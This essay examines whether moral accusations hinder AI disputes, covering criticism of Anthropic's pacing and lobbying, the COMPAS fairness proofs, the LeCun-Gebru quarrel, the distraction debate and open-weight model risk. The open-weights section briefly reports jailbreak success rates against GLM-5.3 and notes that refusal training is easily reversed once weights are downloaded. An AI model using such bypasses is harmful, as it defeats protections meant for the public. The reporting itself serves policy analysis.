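Amodei's own company faced a similar accusation from people who think it is going too fast. On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Within a week, more than 1,000 people had signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

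Several of the charges are claims of fact. The signatories say that Anthropic is racing to build AI that improves itself, which it warns could escape human control, and that it has weakened its safety pledges. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that, according to the organizers, Anthropic in February dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally and was now presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. Anyone can check these claims against the company's policies and share prospectus.

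Other parts of the statement can't be checked this way. Whether a company may build something it considers dangerous so that a less careful rival doesn't build it first is a question of values. It is also partly a question of definition, because "safe" could mean safer than competitors or safe enough to trust. The claims that Anthropic wants power and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors are about motive, and a company can benefit from a reputation for caution that it also deserves.

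Amodei had already defended Anthropic in September, writing that if careful companies did not build the technology, people would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would control it. Anthropic therefore tries to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and push competitors to do better on safety. He also called building AI too fast "reckless", the word his accusers use. Both sides thus share the moral principle that building AI too fast is wrong, but they disagree about how fast is too fast and whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped. The second disagreement depends on a causal claim about what Anthropic's rivals would do, and Koçak and colleagues found claims of this kind at the root of many disagreements.

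The moral accusation brought together signatories with opposite views of the risk, but it gave them no reason to move closer to agreement about it. They include Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement for faster development. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". None of them had to change a forecast to sign. The wording attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so even a person who thinks the danger is imaginary could sign.

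A company's motives are relevant to the technical question, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published twelve days after the statement, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, any forecast of catastrophe depends partly on how companies like his will behave, so it should include evidence about their motives. Their past conduct is probably better evidence than guesses about what their leaders secretly want.

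### Regulatory capture

The same essay drew an accusation from the opposite direction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles for legislation as risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced development. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a company or industry getting the government to regulate in its interest instead of the public's.

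Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that this threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the most advanced companies.

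Both sides could examine this forecast by estimating how many companies will pass the limit in the next few years and what compliance would cost them. Deciding how much cost to startups is worth accepting for better oversight is a value judgment. Critics who call the rules "regulatory capture" also claim that Anthropic wants them because they would help it, but a rule can help both a company and the public.

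Amodei had mentioned this accusation in September, when he wrote that Anthropic kept calling for regulation even though critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He denied the motive but didn't address whether the limit is too low. Sacks had also challenged the companies to prove their sincerity. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

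Anthropic has since taken some steps by itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors seem not to have considered the steps much of a sacrifice, although one morning's share price is very weak evidence of anyone's motives.

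A critic can argue much of this without claiming to know what Amodei wants. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and is willing to grant that his concern is genuine. But Karpf objects that Anthropic is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei would have to answer by explaining who else should set the pace, since defending his sincerity wouldn't address the objection.

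The signatories of the November statement also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety and Sacks make the same claim about the company's motives but want opposite things from the law. The Center complains that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills, while Sacks complains that Anthropic's own bill goes too far.

### How many days?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticised the voluntary steps as too small and called the 14-day promise "lame". He compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. This language makes his opinion clear, but it gives a reader who thinks the cliff is far away no reason to agree.

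The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, quantified its criticism. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), it estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Someone who disagrees can ask how the forecasters modelled the delay and which assumption matters most. Anthropic could accept the figure or reply with a different one.

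Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, did the same for the waiting period, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures are compatible with the estimate of 2 to 3 days because that estimate is for a single delay in training one model, while the waiting period applies to each new frontier model.

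Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock then compared this with their result of 126 days, about a third of a year. This is a serious criticism of his plan, but not of his honesty.

The numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, and they can't be used to determine whether a few days of extra safety are worth the downsides. Amodei called the 14-day wait a small first step, which is consistent with a small effect. The people doing the calculations also have opinions. Lifland and his colleagues want a pause as soon as possible, and Gould and Bostock make a judgment by using "only" in their title.

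Putting the criticism this way made the remaining disagreement easier to find. Lifland praises Amodei for publishing his views and then explains where they differ. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States' lead is too short to allow this without an agreement with China. Amodei, as Lifland reads him, thinks a slowdown at home may be enough. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, and Lifland wrote that development should resume, slowly, if China refused any deal. Each has said what would change his plans, and evidence could bear on both conditions.

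## What happened when moral charges about bias and distraction were tested?

A moral accusation can contain a claim that outsiders can check. In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) wrote above the article, *Machine Bias*, that the software was "biased against blacks". Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge. ProPublica also released its data, so researchers outside the dispute could check the charge themselves.

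### One set of records, two verdicts

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, where judges could use them when deciding whom to release before trial. It then checked who had reoffended, meaning that police arrested them again within two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk.

ProPublica later explained that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants (45%) as higher risk, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants.

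Northpointe started from the scores instead of the outcomes. Hamilton's *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports the company's calculation that, among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had reoffended. A high score therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* blamed the finding of bias on "statistical and technical errors" and said that the "correct classification statistics" did not support it.

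The two sides disagreed about which numbers show bias, but hardly about the numbers themselves. ProPublica itself had found that about 60% of the people with higher scores reoffended, whatever their race. Many people assumed that a better program could satisfy both sides.

### Why no program could pass both tests

Suppose a program assesses two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in Group A and 40 in Group B will reoffend. The program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. By Northpointe's standard, it treats the groups equally.

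| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffenders the program flags | 30 | 24 |
| All the people it flags | 50 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders it flags by mistake | 20 | 16 |
| All non-reoffenders | 50 | 60 |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags by mistake | 40% | 27% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the program flags more people there, including more who will never reoffend. Group A also has fewer people who will never reoffend. Such a person is therefore one and a half times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B, although nobody designed the program to be harsher on Group A.

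The court could insist on equal rates of false flags. If it raised Group B's rate to 40%, the program would flag 24 of the 60 non-reoffenders in that group along with the 24 reoffenders. Only half of the people flagged in Group B would then reoffend, compared with 60% in Group A. A judge who knew this would have reason to take a flag less seriously for members of Group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

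FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags, p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If PPV is the same in two groups but p differs, FPR and FNR can't both be the same. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With these rates and the figures above, the formula gives an FPR of about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica had counted.

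Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three requirements: a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending in each group, the average score among people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and so should the average among people who don't. All three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at equal rates. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal rates. The proof also applies to a judge's own risk estimates, so a court can't avoid the problem by getting rid of the software.

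### What the proof left open

The proof settled whether COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. It also showed that unequal error rates alone do not prove the designers were careless or prejudiced.

But it didn't show that COMPAS was fair. The formula requires some imbalance in errors, but not the particular imbalance found in Broward County. COMPAS caught 72% of the Black reoffenders and 52% of the white ones. If it had caught 60% of each, and flagged people had reoffended at the same rates as before, the formula implies that it would have falsely flagged 37% of Black non-reoffenders and 27% of white ones, a gap less than half the actual size. The formula doesn't show whether anyone could build a version that reached these figures. Chouldechova also found that differences in age, sex, criminal record and type of charge did not fully explain the gap. After she adjusted for them, Black defendants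 who didn't reoffend still had 1.7 times the odds of a high-risk rating that white ones had, down from about 2.6 times.

She then considered what closing the gap would require. One way is to keep flags equally predictive for both groups and flag fewer Black defendants, but COMPAS would then miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Another is to let a flag indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for each group. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* describes how she reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. After this change, 69% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. "You would have to treat people differently," she told ProPublica.

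Choosing between these options is a value judgment. A judge wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone. A defendant who won't reoffend wants the same chance of avoiding a false flag as anyone else who won't. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the score might be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Writing in the *Washington Post*, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) similarly traced the disagreement to "a subtle ethical question".

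The answer may also depend on what the court does with the score. Suppose that, in the example above, everyone flagged gets a year in prison and everyone else goes free. Non-reoffenders would then serve an average of 4.8 months in Group A and 3.2 months in Group B. If being flagged instead led to drug treatment or help finding work, the same errors might benefit Group A.

Some factual questions also remain, because court records show arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, part of the difference in recorded reoffending may come from policing, and every error rate in the dispute could be misleading. More analysis of the same records can't settle whether this is happening.

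*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled its data, which put the two-year reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting it barely changed the rates of false flags, on which ProPublica based its charge. It had more effect on the share of flagged people who reoffended, the basis of Northpointe's main defence. Northpointe had accused ProPublica of many technical errors, but it had used the same data.

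### "Biased" and "correct"

Both sides chose words that made their own measure sound like the only one. ProPublica's word "biased" can mean that error rates differ between groups or that a racial injustice has occurred. A reader who accepts the statistic may think she has to accept the moral judgment too.

Northpointe's technical vocabulary had a similar effect. Hamilton studied the language of both sides, but concentrated on Northpointe because it had a product to protect. She points out that the company used variations on "error", "wrong" and "incorrect" in one sentence about ProPublica's work, and called its own interpretation "proper". No textbook says that the share of flagged people who reoffend is the correct measure of fairness. By using such words, Northpointe presented a choice between values as a matter of competence, and avoided having to explain why defendants should accept its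 choice.

Still, the accusation plausibly helped bring about the research. Within months of the article, four groups of scholars worked on the problem independently. Kleinberg told ProPublica that when he heard about the debate, he hoped to find a way to fix the scores. Hamilton says the debate is credited with starting a wider movement for fairness in algorithms. ProPublica's decision to publish its data probably mattered at least as much as its wording, because it let everyone test their ideas on the same cases. A calmer article with the same data might have led to the same theorem, or it might have drawn few readers.

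### LeCun and Gebru

A quarrel over biased images in June 2020 was much angrier and led to much less research. Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE, a program that takes a blurry picture of a face and searches for a sharp, realistic face that would look the same when blurred. When a Twitter user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He said that PULSE made people look white because it relied on a network trained mostly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was sick of this framing, and that biased datasets don't explain all the harms of machine learning.

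These claims are compatible, because LeCun was explaining one program's mistake, while Gebru was objecting to a general account of why AI harms people. LeCun replied that he had never meant that data was the only cause, and agreed that a model's design, its training objective and the way people use it can also introduce bias. The dispute could have ended there if it had only been about the causes of bias.

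But Gebru was also complaining about whose views get heard. She had co-written *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known study of bias in commercial face analysis. She told LeCun that many scholars had already explained the point and that he should listen to them. People who agreed with her saw his long technical answer as another example of not listening, while some of his supporters thought she was attacking him for saying something true. LeCun later wrote that he admired her work and was sorry that his way of communicating had become the story. Gebru answered that it had become the story because it was part of a pattern of marginalization. At the end of the month, LeCun asked people to stop attacking her and his other critics and said he was leaving Twitter, though he later came back.

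Later research partly supports both positions. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) trained image generators on sets of faces with controlled racial mixes. The generated faces had about the same racial mix as the training data, as LeCun's explanation predicts. However, a common setting that improves image quality made the imbalance worse. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal and colleagues, 2021) studied programs that reconstruct blurry images. It found that a program can represent groups more fairly if it samples from all the plausible originals in proportion to their probability, instead of searching for one good match as PULSE does.

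Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that data is an important cause of bias, but fixing the data is not always enough. In experiments she describes, engineers shrank a network by removing most of its connections. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but it made disproportionately more mistakes on kinds of people who were rare in the data. Since the data stayed the same, the extra errors came from the engineers' choice to shrink the network.

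None of these experiments could have settled the part of the quarrel about respect. Moral language may have made it harder for LeCun and Gebru to notice how much they agreed on, but Twitter, which rewards short and angry replies, may have done so too. Comparing their quarrel with the COMPAS dispute doesn't isolate the effect of moral language either, since ProPublica's charge was at least as serious as Gebru's. But researchers in the COMPAS dispute had a shared set of records and a precise question to work on.

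### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Some researchers who study AI's present harms objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers. In June, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors also called stories about existential risk "fearmongering", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics worry that warnings about existential risk distract regulators, academics and funders.

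The distraction charge includes the causal claim that warnings about extinction reduce the attention or money for present harms. It also implies that people who issue these warnings are neglecting existing victims. A harsher version is that they do so deliberately, to protect AI companies from regulation. If the causal claim is false, the accusation of neglect is much weaker. But even if the claim is true, the accusation could still be unfair, because a large enough danger would justify taking some attention away from smaller ones.

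*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges some critics' claim that talk of extinction leads to hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. It also questions whether more investment must draw attention away from harms. But it accepts that warnings could distract to some extent if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly played down current problems.

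*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines and their opening lines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. For consistency, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

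Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, compared with the control group. If the warnings distract people from these harms, the changes should be negative.

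| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline (p = 0.051) |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

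Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and the third study did not reproduce it. The p-value for impact in that study implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in the second study is unlikely. People in every group of the third study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make members of the public care much less about present harms.

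This result is weak evidence about effects on money or regulators' time. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could be very worried about both, but a foundation with ten million dollars to give away or a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose. The participants also read a handful of headlines once, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, concludes that the result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

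### Is there a fixed pool of attention?

Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, argues that the conflict between the two fields rests mostly on misunderstandings, in particular the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. In a 2024 draft of this chapter, Häggström explained that worry about extinction could either hurt or help AI ethics. If the pool is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But the worry could also make people more interested in the effects of AI generally, and AI ethics would gain too if enough of the new interest and money went to it.

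The draft describes an early study that tried to find out which of these happened. The study tracked several signs of attention and resources for AI ethics after the spring of 2023, when warnings of extinction suddenly filled the news. AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of that year. Häggström points out that this doesn't establish cause, because much else happened at the same time, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-4, and AI ethics might have grown even faster without the warnings. He concluded only that critics were too certain that the warnings do damage.

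Häggström says that his sympathies are mostly with AI safety, which may affect how he sees the rest of the conflict. He reports that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He speculates that some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk because they see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups, and a disaster that kills everyone doesn't fit that view. That may be true of some people, but it is a claim about their psychology, and he makes it after complaining that their arguments are weak. AI ethicists would probably find it no more persuasive than AI safety researchers find the claim that they work for the technology companies.

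Researchers could better test the resource claim by giving grantmakers a fixed budget, randomly assigning some to read warnings about extinction, and comparing how the two groups divide the money. They could also compare how regulators spent their time before and after such warnings became prominent, in countries with more and less coverage of them. No published study appears to have done either.

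### Two fields that rarely write together

Even if the fields don't compete for money, they might be failing to learn from each other. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to sort papers and authors into the two fields, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Among pairs of researchers with one from each field, 16.9% were connected through a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random.

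The division between the fields is real, but some of Roytburg and Miller's figures exaggerate it. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller warn that the links between the fields depend on very few people, because 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the fields run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few people write with many others.

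Co-authorship data also can't show why researchers don't work together. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the division comes from two complaints, the distraction charge and an engineer's complaint that people in AI ethics ask for things like "justice" without saying what to change in a model. They did not test whether either complaint keeps anyone from collaborating. Researchers who study hiring discrimination and researchers who study whether AI systems deceive their operators may simply need different co-authors.

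Bristow and colleagues suspect that a factual disagreement underlies the conflict. AI safety researchers generally think that people will eventually be able to build uncontrollable AI, while AI ethics researchers tend to think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Someone who considers the danger imaginary will naturally see money spent on it as taken from real victims, and may start to doubt the motives of those who request it. The two groups also tend to have different values. Safety researchers try to protect the largest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now. An experiment with headlines could not change either difference.

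The moral accusations seem to have made some people cautious about discussing the conflict at all. Bristow and colleagues did not name anyone who commented on their drafts and withheld several references, citing the sensitivity of the topic. They list the distraction charge among the disputed claims that researchers can test. They also recommend that people say publicly when they agree with the other side, since an admission from someone unexpected is more convincing than another argument from an opponent.

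### Did the critics change their minds?

Nobody seems to have measured this for any of the three disputes. Public reactions give some indication, though the people who react in public may not be typical.

After the proofs about risk scores appeared, ProPublica reported that the racial bias it had found "arises inevitably from the test's design", and called the papers the most far-reaching critique of such algorithms so far. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) presented the research to lawyers as support for challenging COMPAS. Yet Northpointe could have cited the same proofs in its defence, because it had already argued that the unequal errors were a natural result of applying unbiased rules to groups with different scores. Kleinberg and colleagues had deliberately not recommended one definition of fairness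 over another, so both sides could accept the mathematics and keep their conclusions. Northpointe told ProPublica that it had no comment, and officials in Broward County said they had not changed how they used the scores.

People on the other side of the distraction dispute reacted similarly to Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, said the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which is more than the experiments showed. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The 2026 review on anthropomorphism still describes the question as contested.

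Critics may have good reasons for not changing their minds. Someone whose complaint is about research grants can accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's results and still keep the complaint. But an outsider can't easily tell whether critics have such a reason or are changing their standard after seeing the results, because they did not say in advance what evidence would make them withdraw the charge. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, but that did not commit anyone else to accepting that public concern was the right thing to measure.

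## Does moral language stand in the way of agreement on open model weights?

On July 24, 2026, a large group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that urges American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the launch of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed the letter. Critics accused Anthropic, which did not sign, of trying to protect its closed-model business.

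The letter argues that open weights increase competition, let customers keep control of their own data, and allow many outside researchers to look for flaws. It adds that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Opponents mainly cite misuse and the fact that nobody can undo a release. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, ban them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

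Moral arguments for openness focus on monopoly and control. The letter warns that closed models leave "critical technology in the hands of a few providers". In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that open AI could make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Those who argue against openness on moral grounds call it reckless, as Mawyer did when he criticized Meta.

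Yet the two sides agree on a good deal. The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Dario Amodei replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, where he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He denied wanting a ban and denied the commercial motive. But he rejected the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while protecting people against it would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the results should decide whether open ones pose a greater risk.

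Despite the accusation, Amodei said what evidence should settle the matter, which critics in the disputes over bias and distraction had mostly failed to do. Supporters of openness still have reason to be wary of his offer. Alexander notes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the industry is right, then whatever Amodei intends, a policy that allows only harmless open models could soon exclude the most capable open models.

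### Six questions in place of one charge

The most developed attempt to make this dispute answerable is the marginal risk framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Marginal risk is how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk that already exists from closed models or older technologies, such as web search.

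Suppose a critic says it would be reckless to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws. The framework replaces that charge with six steps:

1. Name the threat. Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? A lone criminal and a government's hackers would use it differently.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers have used automated tools to find flaws for many years, so some of the harm would happen anyway.
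3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in several layers, and many pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Estimate the added risk. What could attackers do with this model that they could not do before? A comparison with closed models has to allow for the fact that their safeguards sometimes fail too.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps by using the same model to find and fix flaws first.
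6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. The analysis was incomplete in six of them, and four gave no evidence of added risk. Those studies may still be right, but they couldn't show by themselves that open models make the world more dangerous. For example, one found that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and other researchers replied that the same information is on the internet. Both statements can be true, but people who didn't notice that the two sides were answering different questions could easily conclude that the other side was careless or dishonest.

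The paper has 25 authors, some of whom worked for organizations with a stake in openness, including Meta, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. But their framework doesn't always favour release. They applied it to two cases and judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable added risk, documented victims and few good defences.

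A developer can answer questions like these without defending its character. If it publishes its assessment before a release, the answers also help show whether it was reckless, because they record what it knew at the time. But the framework covers only part of the dispute. Kapoor and colleagues say it can't be used to weigh a release's benefits against its risks or to account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out scenarios in which AI itself takes over, so the framework offers little to someone whose main fear is extinction.

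### What the tests have found

In their 2024 verdict on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. They also knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to automate the search for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and by September Fasano and colleagues judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. The 2024 verdict therefore needs redoing, and because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, anyone can see why without accusing them of naivety.

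Several groups have since measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed by 6 to 7 months. The two organizations used different tests on different models, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

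The gap in months between open and closed models measures the difference in what they can do, not how much harm they cause. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare. People can agree on its length and still disagree about whether to release a model's weights. A supporter of openness can find a six-month head start reassuring, while an opponent can object that criminals will get the same abilities six months later, without safeguards.

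The dispute over GLM-5.3's safeguards is easier to settle than it sounds. Its developer, Z.ai, said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Anthropic said the model came "without meaningful safeguards". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of its own model, Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent evidence is useful. AISI, which doesn't sell models, explains that screening and monitoring work only while the developer controls access, and that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Z.ai could therefore have built real protections that did little once people downloaded the model, a possibility readers would miss if they took "without meaningful safeguards" only as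 an insult.

Developers' assessments of a model depend heavily on what they compare it with. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Compared with those open models, gpt-oss added little on this test. But the top scores were within five points of the estimated level of human experts, which might alarm somebody worried about biological weapons, regardless of which company's model scored that high first.

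Judging each release by the risk it adds can miss how much risk accumulates across releases. If ten successive releases each raised the risk of an attack by 5% over the previous level, each could look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also objects that small increases can compound.

The choice of comparison matters even more for GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. GLM-5.3 adds nothing new compared with Mythos, but it may add a great deal to what criminals can use, because Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected defenders.

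There is little evidence of real attacks. By October 6, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco describes Nathan Lambert's argument that day that this weakened the case for banning open models. It does count against forecasts of immediate disaster, but attackers rarely announce their tools, and a month is a short time. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. It is still unclear how often criminals use this ability.

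Researchers have learned much more about what open models can do than about how much danger they add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says that the marginal-risk approach helps resolve debate, but that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

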